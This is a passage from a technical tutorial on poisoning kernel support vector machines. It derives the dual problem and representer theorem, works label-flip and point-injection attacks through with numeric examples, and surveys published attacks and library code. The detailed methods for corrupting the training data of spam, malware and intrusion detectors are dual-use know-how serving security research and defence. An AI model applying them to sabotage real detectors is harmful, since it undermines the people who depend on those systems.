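# Poisoning kernel support vector machines through the dual problem and the representer theorem

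## Kernel support vector machines, the dual problem and the attacker's task

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. It places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the examples on either side. Security teams have used SVMs to detect spam, malware and network intrusions, where some of the training examples come from people who want the detector to fail. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. The attacker adds examples or changes labels so that the classifier trained on the data makes errors that benefit the attacker.

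Many SVMs map each input into a larger space. For one very common choice of that space, the trained classifier is a vector with infinitely many coordinates, so an attacker trying to change it cannot store it or track its changes coordinate by coordinate. Published attacks avoid this difficulty with two pieces of standard theory. The dual problem restates training as a search over one number per training point. The representer theorem guarantees that the trained vector is a weighted sum of the mapped training points.

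### Hinge loss, feature maps and kernels

Take $n$ training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ equal to $-1$ or $+1$. A linear SVM gives each input a score $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ and predicts the sign of the score. Training picks the weight vector $w$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)).$$

The terms in the sum are the hinge loss. A point has zero loss if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Otherwise, its loss increases linearly as its score moves in the wrong direction. For example, a positive point with score 0.4 has loss 0.6, and one with score $-1$ has loss 2. The squared length of $w$ is the regulariser. The distance from the boundary to the places where the score reaches $\pm1$ is $1/\|w\|$, so a short $w$ means a wide margin. The constant $C$ weights the hinge loss against the regulariser,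 and a small $C$ means strong regularisation.

Many data sets have no good linear boundary. The usual remedy is a feature map $\phi$, which sends each input to a space where a linear boundary does better. The learner then needs inner products between mapped points, and a kernel is a function that returns them directly: $K(x,x') = \langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, review which functions qualify. A function is a kernel exactly when, for any set of points, the matrix of values $K_{ij} = K(x_i,x_j)$ satisfies $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K_{ij} \ge 0$ for all real numbers $c_i$, a property they call positive definiteness.

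The linear kernel $\langle x,x'\rangle$ leaves the inputs unchanged. A polynomial kernel such as $(\langle x,x'\rangle + 1)^2$ corresponds to a finite-dimensional feature map $\phi$. For one-dimensional inputs it expands to $1 + 2xx' + x^2x'^2$, so $\phi(x) = (1, \sqrt2\,x, x^2)$ and the weight vector has three coordinates. The number of coordinates grows fast with the input dimension. A degree-three polynomial kernel on 784-pixel images needs about 81 million, but an attacker with enough memory could still store the weight vector.

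The Gaussian kernel, $K(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, is different. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For one-dimensional inputs, *Spatial Analysis Made Easy with Linear Regression and Kernels* (2019) splits it into $e^{-\gamma x^2}\,e^{-\gamma x'^2}\,e^{2\gamma xx'}$ and expands the last factor as a Taylor series. Each term of the series is a product of something in $x$ and the same thing in $x'$, so the coordinates of the feature map are

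$$\phi_k(x) = e^{-\gamma x^2}\sqrt{\frac{(2\gamma)^k}{k!}}\;x^k,\qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The feature map $\phi(x)$ has infinitely many coordinates, and so does $w$. In *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel*, Cotter, Keshet and Srebro (2011) truncate the series to train faster, and they bound the error in terms of the degree at which they stop. Truncation can still leave a large error. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $x = 4$, the squared length of $\phi(x)$ is exactly 1, but the first eleven coordinates contribute only 0.08 of it. No other choice of coordinates would give an exact finite map, because the Gaussian kernel is strictly positive definite, as Hofmann and colleagues note. This means that the images of any number of distinct points are linearly independent, which is impossible in a finite-dimensional space.

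### The dual problem

To derive the dual, give each point a slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$ that stands for its hinge loss and must satisfy $\xi_i \ge 1 - y_i\langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle$. Attach a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to that inequality and a multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$ to $\xi_i \ge 0$. The Lagrangian is

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i - \sum_i \alpha_i\big(y_i\langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle - 1 + \xi_i\big) - \sum_i \mu_i\xi_i.$$

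Setting the derivative in $w$ to zero gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \phi(x_i)$. Setting the derivative in $\xi_i$ to zero gives $\alpha_i + \mu_i = C$, and since neither multiplier can be negative, $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$. Put both back and the slacks cancel. What remains is $\sum_i\alpha_i - \tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha$, which the dual maximises. With the sign turned round, the learner solves

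$$\min_{\alpha}\;\tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha - \sum_i \alpha_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\qquad Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i,x_j).$$

The dual problem has $n$ unknowns whatever the dimension of $\phi$, and the inputs enter only through the kernel matrix. Chiu, Lin and Lin, in *Two-variable Dual Coordinate Descent Methods for Linear SVM with/without the Bias Term*, point out that a linear SVM solver can store $w$ and update it quickly after each step. A kernel solver has to compute a row of kernel values instead, because $w$ may be infinite-dimensional. An attacker who retrains the victim's model hundreds of times repeats this slower computation in every run.

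Most textbook SVMs also have a bias $b$, with $f(x) = \langle w,\phi(x)\rangle + b$, so that the boundary need not pass through the origin of the feature space. If the objective leaves $b$ unpenalised, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $b$ to zero adds the constraint $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$, or $y^\top\alpha = 0$, to the dual. Appending a constant 1 to every mapped input instead makes $b$ one more coordinate of $w$. This removes the constraint, leaving only the bounds on each $\alpha_i$, and replaces $K$ with $K + 1$.

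Papers on attacks differ in how they treat the bias $b$. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) and *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) keep it separate, along with its constraint in the dual. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017), the central paper on this subject, absorbs it into $w$ "without loss of generality". That claim is slightly too strong, because the regulariser then shrinks $b$ too, and the trained classifier is in general slightly different. LIBSVM, one of the two software packages they trained with, keeps the constraint in its standard classifier, so the paper's formulas and experiments may not match exactly on this point.

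With the Gaussian kernel, one can drop the bias. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2011), in *Training SVMs Without Offset*, argue that the geometric argument for a bias fails in feature spaces this large. In their experiments, SVMs without a bias were about as accurate and trained much faster. They credit the speed to a new stopping rule and a new way of choosing which dual variables to update, neither of which carries over easily to an SVM with a bias. With a bias, a solver must change at least two dual variables at a time to maintain $y^\top\alpha = 0$. This constraint also affects the attacker, because flipping a label changes the feasible set as well as $Q$, and no dual variable can change alone.

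### The representer theorem

The derivation above already produced $w$ as a sum over training points. The representer theorem reaches the same form without any duality, and for a much larger family of learners. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba published the original at the start of the 1970s, for squared loss or hard constraints on the outputs. The hinge loss falls outside that version. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, prove one that covers it. Suppose that a learner minimises

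$$c\big(\langle w,\phi(x_1)\rangle, \dots, \langle w,\phi(x_n)\rangle\big) + g(\|w\|),$$

where $c$ is any cost that depends on $w$ only through the scores of the training points, and $g$ is strictly increasing. Then every minimiser has the form $w = \sum_i c_i\phi(x_i)$ for some real coefficients $c_i$.

The proof splits any candidate into $w = u + v$, where $u$ lies in the span of the mapped training points and $v$ is orthogonal to all of them. The score of training point $j$ is $\langle u,\phi(x_j)\rangle + \langle v,\phi(x_j)\rangle$, and the second inner product is zero, so $v$ has no effect on the loss. Since $\|w\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, removing a nonzero $v$ strictly lowers the regulariser without changing the loss. Any minimiser therefore has $v = 0$.

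This does not depend on convexity or on the dimension of the space. Schölkopf and colleagues show that, with an unpenalised bias, the solution takes the same form plus a constant.

The theorem leaves the coefficients open. For the SVM, the dual supplies them as $c_i = \alpha_i y_i$:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i y_i\,\phi(x_i),\qquad f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x),\qquad \|w\|^2 = \alpha^\top Q\alpha.$$

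Scores and lengths are now finite sums of kernel values. The formula also contains the training labels explicitly, which is why it appeals to an attacker who can change them. But $\alpha$ also depends on the labels, because it solves a problem whose matrix $Q$ contains all of them. An attacker who varies $y_i$ while holding $\alpha$ fixed is therefore using an approximation.

### Margin, error and reserve points

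The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the equations and inequalities that single out the optimum of the dual. For an SVM they tie each dual variable to the score of its point. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov sort the training set accordingly:

| Set | Dual variable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | $\alpha_i = 0$ | $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$ |
| Margin points | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ | $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ |
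| Error points | $\alpha_i = C$ | $y_i f(x_i) \le 1$ |

A reserve point has no weight in the sum for $w$, so the owner could delete it without changing the classifier. Margin points lie exactly on the edge of the margin. The word "error" in the last row is slightly misleading, because error points include those that are classified correctly but lie inside the margin, such as a point with $y_i f(x_i) = 0.4$.

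These sets matter to an attacker because they determine how the solution changes when the data change slightly. As long as no point crosses from one set to another, the dual variables of the error points stay at $C$, those of the reserve points stay at 0, and those of the margin points shift smoothly to keep those points' scores at exactly 1. The change in the solution can then be found by solving a system of linear equations. When a point does cross, the formula changes. An attacker's own point can also enter the reserve set, where moving it slightly has no effect on the solution.

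### Four points worked by hand

A very small data set is enough to check all of this. Put training points at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, with labels $-,-,+,+$. Use the Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 0.5$, no bias, and $C = 1$. Only the distances between points matter: a distance of 1 gives $e^{-0.5} = 0.6065$, a distance of 2 gives 0.1353, a distance of 3 gives 0.0111 and a distance of 4 gives 0.0003. The kernel matrix is

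| | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.6065 | 0.0111 | 0.0003 |
| **1** | 0.6065 | 1 | 0.1353 | 0.0111 |
| **3** | 0.0111 | 0.1353 | 1 | 0.6065 |
| **4** | 0.0003 | 0.0111 | 0.6065 | 1 |

and $Q$ is the same matrix with a minus sign on every entry that pairs a negative point with a positive one. Suppose that all four are margin points. Then each row of $Q\alpha$ must equal 1. The data are symmetric about 2, so the two outer points share a value $a$ and the two inner points share a value $p$, and the four equations collapse to two:

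$$0.9997\,a + 0.5954\,p = 1,\qquad 0.5954\,a + 0.8647\,p = 1.$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.528$ and $p \approx 0.793$, so $\alpha \approx (0.528, 0.793, 0.793, 0.528)$. Both values lie strictly between 0 and 1, which confirms the guess that every point is a margin point. The classifier is

$$f(x) = -0.528\,K(0,x) - 0.793\,K(1,x) + 0.793\,K(3,x) + 0.528\,K(4,x).$$

At $x = 1$ the four terms are $-0.320$, $-0.793$, $+0.107$ and $+0.006$, which add up to $-1$, as they should for a negative point on the margin. The score is zero at $x = 2$, halfway between the classes. Since $Q\alpha$ is a vector of ones, $\|w\|^2$ equals the sum of the dual variables, 2.642, so we can find it without computing the coordinates of $w$. Every point has zero hinge loss, so the original objective is half of $\|w\|^2$, or 1.321. The dual objective in its maximising form is $2.642 - 1.321 = 1.321$. This equality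 between the two objectives proves that the solution is optimal.

By symmetry, this solution satisfies $y^\top\alpha = 0$, so an SVM with a separate bias would learn the same classifier with $b = 0$. The equality no longer holds if an attacker flips any one of the four labels.

### What the attacker has to solve

Suppose the attacker can flip labels. Let $z_i = 1$ mark a flipped label and $z_i = 0$ an untouched one, so that the contaminated label is $y'_i = y_i(1-2z_i)$, and let a budget $B$ cap the number of flips. The attacker's problem is

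$$\max_{z\in\{0,1\}^n} U(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i \le B,\qquad w = \sum_i \alpha_i y'_i\phi(x_i),$$

$$\text{where } \alpha \text{ minimises } \tfrac12\alpha^\top Q'\alpha - \sum_i\alpha_i \text{ over } 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\qquad Q'_{ij} = y'_i y'_j K(x_i,x_j).$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation among its constraints. The attacker poisons the training data, the learner trains on it, and only then can the attacker measure the attack's effect.

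The function $U$ encodes the attacker's goal. Xiao and colleagues assume the attacker wants as many mistakes as possible, and they measure the damage by the regularised hinge loss of the poisoned classifier on the original labels. Zhao and colleagues allow any goal expressible as an objective model $w^*$, a classifier that the victim's should come to resemble, and define $U$ as the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. In what they call an integrity attack, the attacker targets particular test inputs, such as certain spam messages that should get through, and trains $w^*$ on those inputs with the desired labels. In an availability attack, the attacker wants general failure and trains $w^*$ on the training set with every label reversed. For the Gaussian kernel, $w$ and $w^*$ are infinite-dimensional, so Zhao and colleagues use random Fourier features, a finite-dimensional random map whose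 inner products approximate the kernel.

An attacker who cannot change existing labels may still be able to add data. In the attack by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker inserts one new point $x_c$ with a fixed label and chooses its position to maximise the hinge loss on a separate validation set. The problem is still bilevel, but the attacker's variable is now continuous. Moving $x_c$ smoothly changes one row and one column of the kernel matrix, whereas flipping a label leaves the kernel matrix unchanged and reverses signs in $Q$. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) traces the history from Biggio's 2012 paper through Xiao's budgeted bilevel formulation to Zhao's in 2017, and classes them all as label poisoning. That term fits the 2012 attack only loosely, because the attack starts with a copy of a real point with its label reversed but then optimises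 the copy's position.

The kind of access an attacker can realistically get depends on where the data come from. Biggio and colleagues argue for injection because an attacker usually cannot reach a stored training database but can often add data to it. Malware researchers, for example, collect samples from public repositories and from honeypots (decoy machines left open to attack), and anyone can send malware to those. An attacker can gain access to labels when the owner outsources the labelling. Zhao and colleagues mention crowdsourcing platforms and spam filters that learn from what users mark as spam. Xiao and colleagues add online malware detectors that ask users to confirm a verdict, and crowdsourcing sites for paid spam campaigns, whose operators can pollute the data that researchers gather from the sites to detect them.

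All these attacks assume an attacker who knows a great deal. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) divides that knowledge into the training set, the way the system turns real objects into features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback from the deployed classifier. The 2012 injection attack assumes the attacker knows the training set and the algorithm. The 2012 paper concedes that knowing the training set is generally unrealistic, but argues that the attacker could collect a substitute sample from the same source, and that a defender should want to know the worst case anyway. The second argument seems to me sounder for a defender, who gains little from a guarantee that depends on the attacker's ignorance.

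In part of their paper, Zhao and colleagues drop the assumption. The attacker does not know how the victim works, so it computes flips against a substitute model and hopes they also work on the victim.

Finding the best flips is hard even for an attacker with full knowledge. Xiao and colleagues describe it as an NP-hard subset selection problem with SVM training as a subproblem, and Zhao and colleagues call their version a mixed-integer bilevel program that is generally hard to solve. In the four-point example, a budget of two flips leaves 11 possible labellings, few enough to train an SVM on each. With 100 training points, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 labels to flip. The attacker also cannot score each flip separately and take the best 20, because every flip changes $Q'$ and with it the dual variables of the other points, so two flips that have little effect separately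 may have a large effect together, or the reverse.

The difficulty disappears when $C$ is small enough that every point is an error point under every labelling, because all the dual variables then equal $C$ and no flip can change them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) treats this case for an attacker who wants to change a single prediction. The score of a test input $x$ is $C\sum_i y_i K(x_i,x)$, and each flip reverses the sign of one term. The attacker ranks the terms that support the current prediction and flips the largest first until the score changes sign. The paper includes a proof that no smaller set of flips would work. In the four-point example, the condition on $C$ holds for any value below about 0.57, the reciprocal of the largest row sum of the kernel matrix. It fails at $C = 1$, where all four dual variables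 of the clean solution are below $C$ and can change when a label is flipped.

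## Moving an injected training point by differentiating the dual solution

Because an injected point can move gradually, its attacker can follow a gradient instead of searching through combinations of flips. In the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker climbs the validation hinge loss as a function of the position of the injected point $x_c$, whose label $y_c$ stays fixed:

$$\max_{x_c}\; L(x_c) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f(x_k)\big),$$

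where $f$ is the classifier trained on the original data plus $x_c$. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to $x_c$, moves $x_c$ a short way uphill and retrains the SVM.

The gradient of $L$ with respect to $x_c$ is hard to compute because $x_c$ affects $L$ only through the trained classifier, and no explicit formula gives that classifier as a function of $x_c$. However, the KKT conditions must hold both before and after $x_c$ moves, so they can be used to find how the classifier changes.

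### From the KKT conditions to a gradient

With the separate bias $b$ that Biggio and colleagues keep, the score of a validation point $k$ in the direction of its label is

$$y_k f(x_k) = \sum_j Q_{kj}\alpha_j + y_k b,\qquad Q_{kj} = y_k y_j K(x_k,x_j).$$

Moving $x_c$ changes the kernel value between $x_k$ and $x_c$. It also changes the dual variables of the margin points, written $\alpha_s$ below, and the bias. The other dual variables stay at 0 or $C$, provided that no point changes set. The derivative therefore has three terms:

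$$\frac{\partial\, y_k f(x_k)}{\partial x_c} = \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_c} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}.$$

The attacker can compute the first term directly after training. To get the other two, differentiate the equalities that the solution has to keep satisfying. Every margin point must stay exactly on the margin, and $y^\top\alpha$ must stay at zero:

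$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c} + y_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c} = 0,\qquad y_s^\top\frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c} = 0.$$

For each coordinate of $x_c$, this is a linear system with one equation per margin point plus one more, and equally many unknowns. In matrix form,

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top\\ y_s & Q_{ss}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b/\partial x_c\\ \partial\alpha_s/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix} = -\alpha_c\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}.$$

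The matrix on the left is the same for every coordinate, so one inversion is enough even for an image with hundreds of pixels. With $v = Q_{ss}^{-1}y_s$ and $\zeta = y_s^\top v$, the solution is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} = -\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\,v^\top\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c},\qquad \frac{\partial\alpha_s}{\partial x_c} = -\alpha_c\Big(Q_{ss}^{-1} - \frac{vv^\top}{\zeta}\Big)\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}.$$

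Now substitute these into the derivative of the score. Only validation points with positive hinge loss contribute, and their loss rises as their score falls, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\alpha_c\sum_{k:\,y_k f(x_k)<1}\Big(\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + M_k\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}\Big),\qquad M_k = -Q_{ks}\Big(Q_{ss}^{-1}-\frac{vv^\top}{\zeta}\Big) - \frac{y_k v^\top}{\zeta}.$$

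The formulas in the 2012 paper and the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues both omit the leading minus sign, so anyone who codes them as printed will move the point in the direction that lowers the attacker's objective. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give a simplified version with the correct signs in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, and note that the gradient is proportional to $\alpha_c$, which tends to be larger when regularisation is weak. Since $\alpha_c$ cannot exceed $C$, a defender can limit the influence of a single point by choosing a small $C$.

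The derivation is exact when $x_c$ is an error point, with $\alpha_c = C$, but incomplete when $x_c$ is on the margin. In that case, moving $x_c$ also changes its own margin condition, because its kernel values with all the other training points change. The published system leaves out most of those terms.

### Kernel derivatives and real inputs

Apart from quantities that come out of training, the gradient depends on the attack point only through the derivatives of $Q_{ic} = y_i y_c K(x_i,x_c)$. The labels are constants, so what remains is the derivative of the kernel:

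| Kernel | $K(x_i,x_c)$ | $\partial K(x_i,x_c)/\partial x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\langle x_i,x_c\rangle$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial | $(\langle x_i,x_c\rangle+R)^d$ | $d\,(\langle x_i,x_c\rangle+R)^{d-1}x_i$ |
| Gaussian | $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_c\rVert^2)$ | $2\gamma K(x_i,x_c)(x_i-x_c)$ |

Each derivative is a vector with one component per input feature. For the Gaussian kernel, $\phi(x_c)$ has infinitely many coordinates, but the gradient for a 784-pixel image still has 784 components. The attacker adds a multiple of the gradient to the current image and gets another image.

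Biggio and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks on nonlinear learners, which chose the best vector in feature space. But most vectors in feature space correspond to no input. Under the Gaussian kernel, every input maps to a vector of length 1, since $K(x,x)=1$. The midpoint between the images of two different inputs has length less than 1, so no input maps to it and an attacker cannot inject it.

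The attacker may also be unable to turn a list of feature values back into a real input. Pixel values already form an image, but a spam filter may turn an email into features through steps that are hard to reverse. Biggio and colleagues left that problem open. They also assume that the attacker controls the injected point's label, which fails if a person or another trusted source assigns the labels.

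The kernels also differ in how far the attack point can usefully move from the data. With the linear kernel, the derivative is $x_i$ wherever $x_c$ is, and the validation loss can keep growing as $x_c$ moves away from the data, so the attacker has to confine the point to a box. With the Gaussian kernel, the derivative is largest when $x_c$ is $1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$ away from $x_i$ and approaches zero as the distance grows. A point far from all the others therefore has almost no effect on them and almost no gradient to move it back toward them.

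### A fifth point in the four-point example

This example reuses the four training points at 0, 1, 3 and 4, with the same labels, kernel and $C$. It has no bias, so the linear system loses its first row and column. The validation set is a single positive point at 2.5. The clean classifier gives this point a score of 0.591, so the loss is 0.409.

The attacker copies the positive point at 3 and labels the copy negative. Retraining gives dual variables of 0.612 and 0.640 for the points at 0 and 1, and 1 for the other three, including the copy. The points at 0 and 1 are therefore margin points and the other three are error points. The two points at 3 cancel in the sum for $w$. The score at 2.5 falls to 0.090 and the loss rises to 0.910, before any optimisation of the copy's position.

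Which way should the copy move? The derivative of $K(x_c, 2.5)$ at $x_c=3$ is $0.8825\times(2.5-3) = -0.441$. The copy enters the score with weight $-1$, so the direct effect on the score at 2.5 is $+0.441$ per unit of movement to the right. The response of the two margin points solves

$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0.6065\\ 0.6065 & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\alpha_0'\\ \alpha_1'\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.0333\\ 0.2707\end{bmatrix},$$

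which gives $\alpha_0' = -0.207$ and $\alpha_1' = 0.396$. Multiplied by their kernel values at 2.5, these change the score by $0.207\times0.0439 - 0.396\times0.3247 = -0.120$. The total is 0.322, so the attacker should move the copy left, and the loss should rise at a rate of 0.322 per unit.

Holding the dual variables fixed would give the same direction but a rate of 0.441, more than a third too high. As the copy moves left, it gets closer to the two genuine negative points, which then need smaller weights to stay on the margin. This undoes part of the damage.

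### Why the steps are small, and how the attack stalls

The gradient is valid only while every point stays in its set, which in the example holds only over a short distance. When the copy is at 3, the positive point at 4 has a score of 0.993, so it is barely an error point. When the copy reaches 2.988, that score reaches 1, the point joins the margin set, and its dual variable starts to fall. A step of 0.01 stays inside the valid range, and the predicted rise in loss, 0.0032, matches the rise after retraining. A step of 0.1 leaves that range, and the loss rises by 0.045 instead of the predicted 0.032. The error favours the attacker here, but that isn't guaranteed.

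Biggio and colleagues point out that the largest safe step in a given direction is generally hard to determine. They used a small constant step rather than a line search, a common method that tries several step lengths and keeps the best, because updating the SVM after a long step could take too much computation. After each step they updated the SVM with an incremental training method by Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio, whose 2001 paper also supplied the idea of differentiating the KKT conditions. According to the 2014 chapter, the SVM can be fully retrained at every step if the data set is small enough. The attack stops when a step no longer raises the loss by more than a threshold.

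If we continue the example until the copy stops moving, it settles near 2.55. The validation point's score is then about $-0.035$, so the classifier gets it wrong, and its loss is 1.035. Reversing the label caused most of the increase in loss, but the score fell below zero only after the copy moved. The loss is not concave in $x_c$, so in general gradient ascent reaches a local maximum, and another starting point may lead to a higher one.

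The attack can also fail completely. Suppose the attacker had placed the negative point at 0.5, between the two genuine negative points. The clean classifier's score there is $-1.13$, which is beyond the margin on the correct side. The new point therefore joins the training set as a reserve point with $\alpha_c=0$, and the classifier does not change. Every term of the gradient contains the factor $\alpha_c$, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to move the point in. Biggio and colleagues warn that a point that starts outside such a region can later drift into one if it starts too close to the boundary of the class whose label it carries.

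### The 2012 experiments

The first test used artificial data in two dimensions, where the whole loss surface can be drawn. Each class followed a Gaussian distribution, centred at $(-1.5, 0)$ for the negative class and $(1.5, 0)$ for the positive, with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. Biggio and colleagues retrained the SVM for attack positions across a square region and compared the results with the path of the gradient attack. The attack point moved to a corner of the box that confined it when the kernel was linear, but with the Gaussian kernel it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the region.

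The better-known result comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The SVM had to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. It trained on 100 images, the attacker used 500 more for validation, and the test set had about 2,000 images per digit. In the runs shown, one injected image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The first step of each run shows the effect of reversing the label alone, and the error climbed well above that level as the attack altered the image. The bottom of the 7 visibly straightened until it resembled a 1, and the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8.

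The 2014 chapter reports that each single-image run was the best of five restarts, which makes the result less dramatic. In a separate experiment without restarts, averaged over random training sets, the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach 15–20% error. Results varied a lot between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small samples.

The MNIST test used only the linear kernel, whose weight vector has 784 coordinates and can be written explicitly, so the test provides little evidence about kernels that require the dual formulation. The 2012 paper's evidence for the Gaussian kernel is its two-dimensional picture.

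Even against a linear SVM, an attacker may not need to differentiate the dual solution. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) reran the gradient attack on two of the same digit pairs, with 400 training images, and compared it with a heuristic that never trains the victim's model. The heuristic builds each poison image by combining examples of one class so that the result looks as typical of that class as possible, then gives it the other label. It did about as much damage as the gradient attack, and more when regularisation was weak. It took about 11 seconds to produce 100 poison images, while the gradient attack took 123 to 168. Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear classifiers to future work, so their result does not show whether the gradient is worth computing with a Gaussian kernel.

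### Steering the learner towards a chosen model

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, start from the same observation and put it to a different use. Their attacker wants the victim to learn an objective model $w^*$. The attacker may change the features of every training point but none of the labels, and pays for the size of the changes:

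$$\min_X\; \tfrac12\|w(X)-w^*\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|X-X_0\|_F^2,$$

where $X_0$ holds the original features, $X$ the altered ones, and $w(X)$ is what the SVM learns from $X$. The second norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the entries.

Mei and Zhu replace the training problem with its KKT conditions, which turns two nested optimisations into one with equations as constraints. The implicit function theorem then gives the derivative of the learned weights with respect to the data, if the equations are smooth and a certain matrix is invertible. The method covers any learner with a convex, sufficiently regular objective, and they work it out for logistic and linear regression as well. They still follow a gradient to a solution, whereas later work on label flips keeps the KKT conditions as constraints and solves the resulting problem exactly.

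For the SVM, their derivative of $w$ with respect to a training point $x_i$ is $\alpha_i y_i$ times the identity matrix if the point incurs hinge loss, and zero otherwise. This treats the dual variables as constants and ignores how they change when the point moves, which Biggio and colleagues compute by solving a linear system. In the four-point example, the same shortcut gives 0.441 instead of 0.322. The attack is also linear and needs $w^*$ as an explicit list of numbers, which nobody can write out for a Gaussian kernel.

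Mei and Zhu tested their SVM attack on 1,600 wines, each described by 11 measurements and labelled good or bad. The attacker wanted to make alcohol content look like the only thing that mattered. They built $w^*$ by relabelling the wines according to alcohol alone and training an SVM on the result. Their attack reduced the distance to $w^*$ to zero, with the second term of the objective at 370. A simple baseline, which moved each wine to the nearest position with zero hinge loss under $w^*$, reached the same goal with that term at 515. They left attacks that change labels for future work, because a label cannot change by a small amount.

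### What later implementations kept

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, but the 2012 gradient is still implemented in two open-source libraries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* module contains what its documentation calls a "close implementation", which uses the 2014 formula, a constant step size and a stopping rule based on the change in loss. This implementation does not guarantee a successful attack. In one of the toolbox's demonstration notebooks, adding one point to 68 training flowers moves the boundary of a linear SVM but does not change its accuracy on the training data or on the test set, which has only ten flowers.

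SecML, the other library, uses the corrected gradient from Demontis and colleagues. They brought back the line search that the 2012 paper had ruled out, with at most 20 trial steps per update, and report that the attack typically converges after about a hundred updates. The code by Biggio and Demontis, in *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, returns a zero gradient when $\alpha_c=0$, so the attack still stalls there. When there are no margin points, it uses only the direct kernel term. It also adds a tiny constant to the diagonal of the linear system's matrix to keep it invertible. A worked example in SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* attacks a Gaussian-kernel SVM trained on 100 two-dimensional points. Adding 20 poison points lowers test accuracy from 94% to 88%, a modest drop given that they make up a sixth of the final training set.

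In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) explain that differentiating the KKT conditions takes too much computation for neural networks, so they trace the steps of training backwards instead. Researchers still study the older models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests injected points on eight data sets, including Spambase, the collection of emails on which Mei and Zhu had trained a logistic regression filter to ignore the word "credit".

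## Flipping labels by relaxing them to continuous values

Labels are discrete, so an attacker cannot move them in small steps along a gradient, as they can an injected point. The earlier way around this is to guess good sets of flips and test them. The later one is to treat the labels as real numbers, follow a gradient and round at the end.

### The 2011 heuristic

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed correcting the kernel matrix as a defence. The attack generates many candidate sets of label flips and keeps the set that produces the highest test error.

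The method generates candidates at random but is more likely to flip reserve points, as Xiao and colleagues explain. A reserve point whose label is flipped will probably become a margin or error point and pull the boundary towards itself. Flipping a point that already has a large dual variable has less effect.

The method also tries to make the flips work together. It draws a random hyperplane in feature space and favours positive points on one side of it and negative points on the other, so that all the flips turn the boundary in the same direction. In the version that Xiao and colleagues give, each point gets a value

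$$v_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{C} - \beta_1 s_i - \beta_2 q_i,$$

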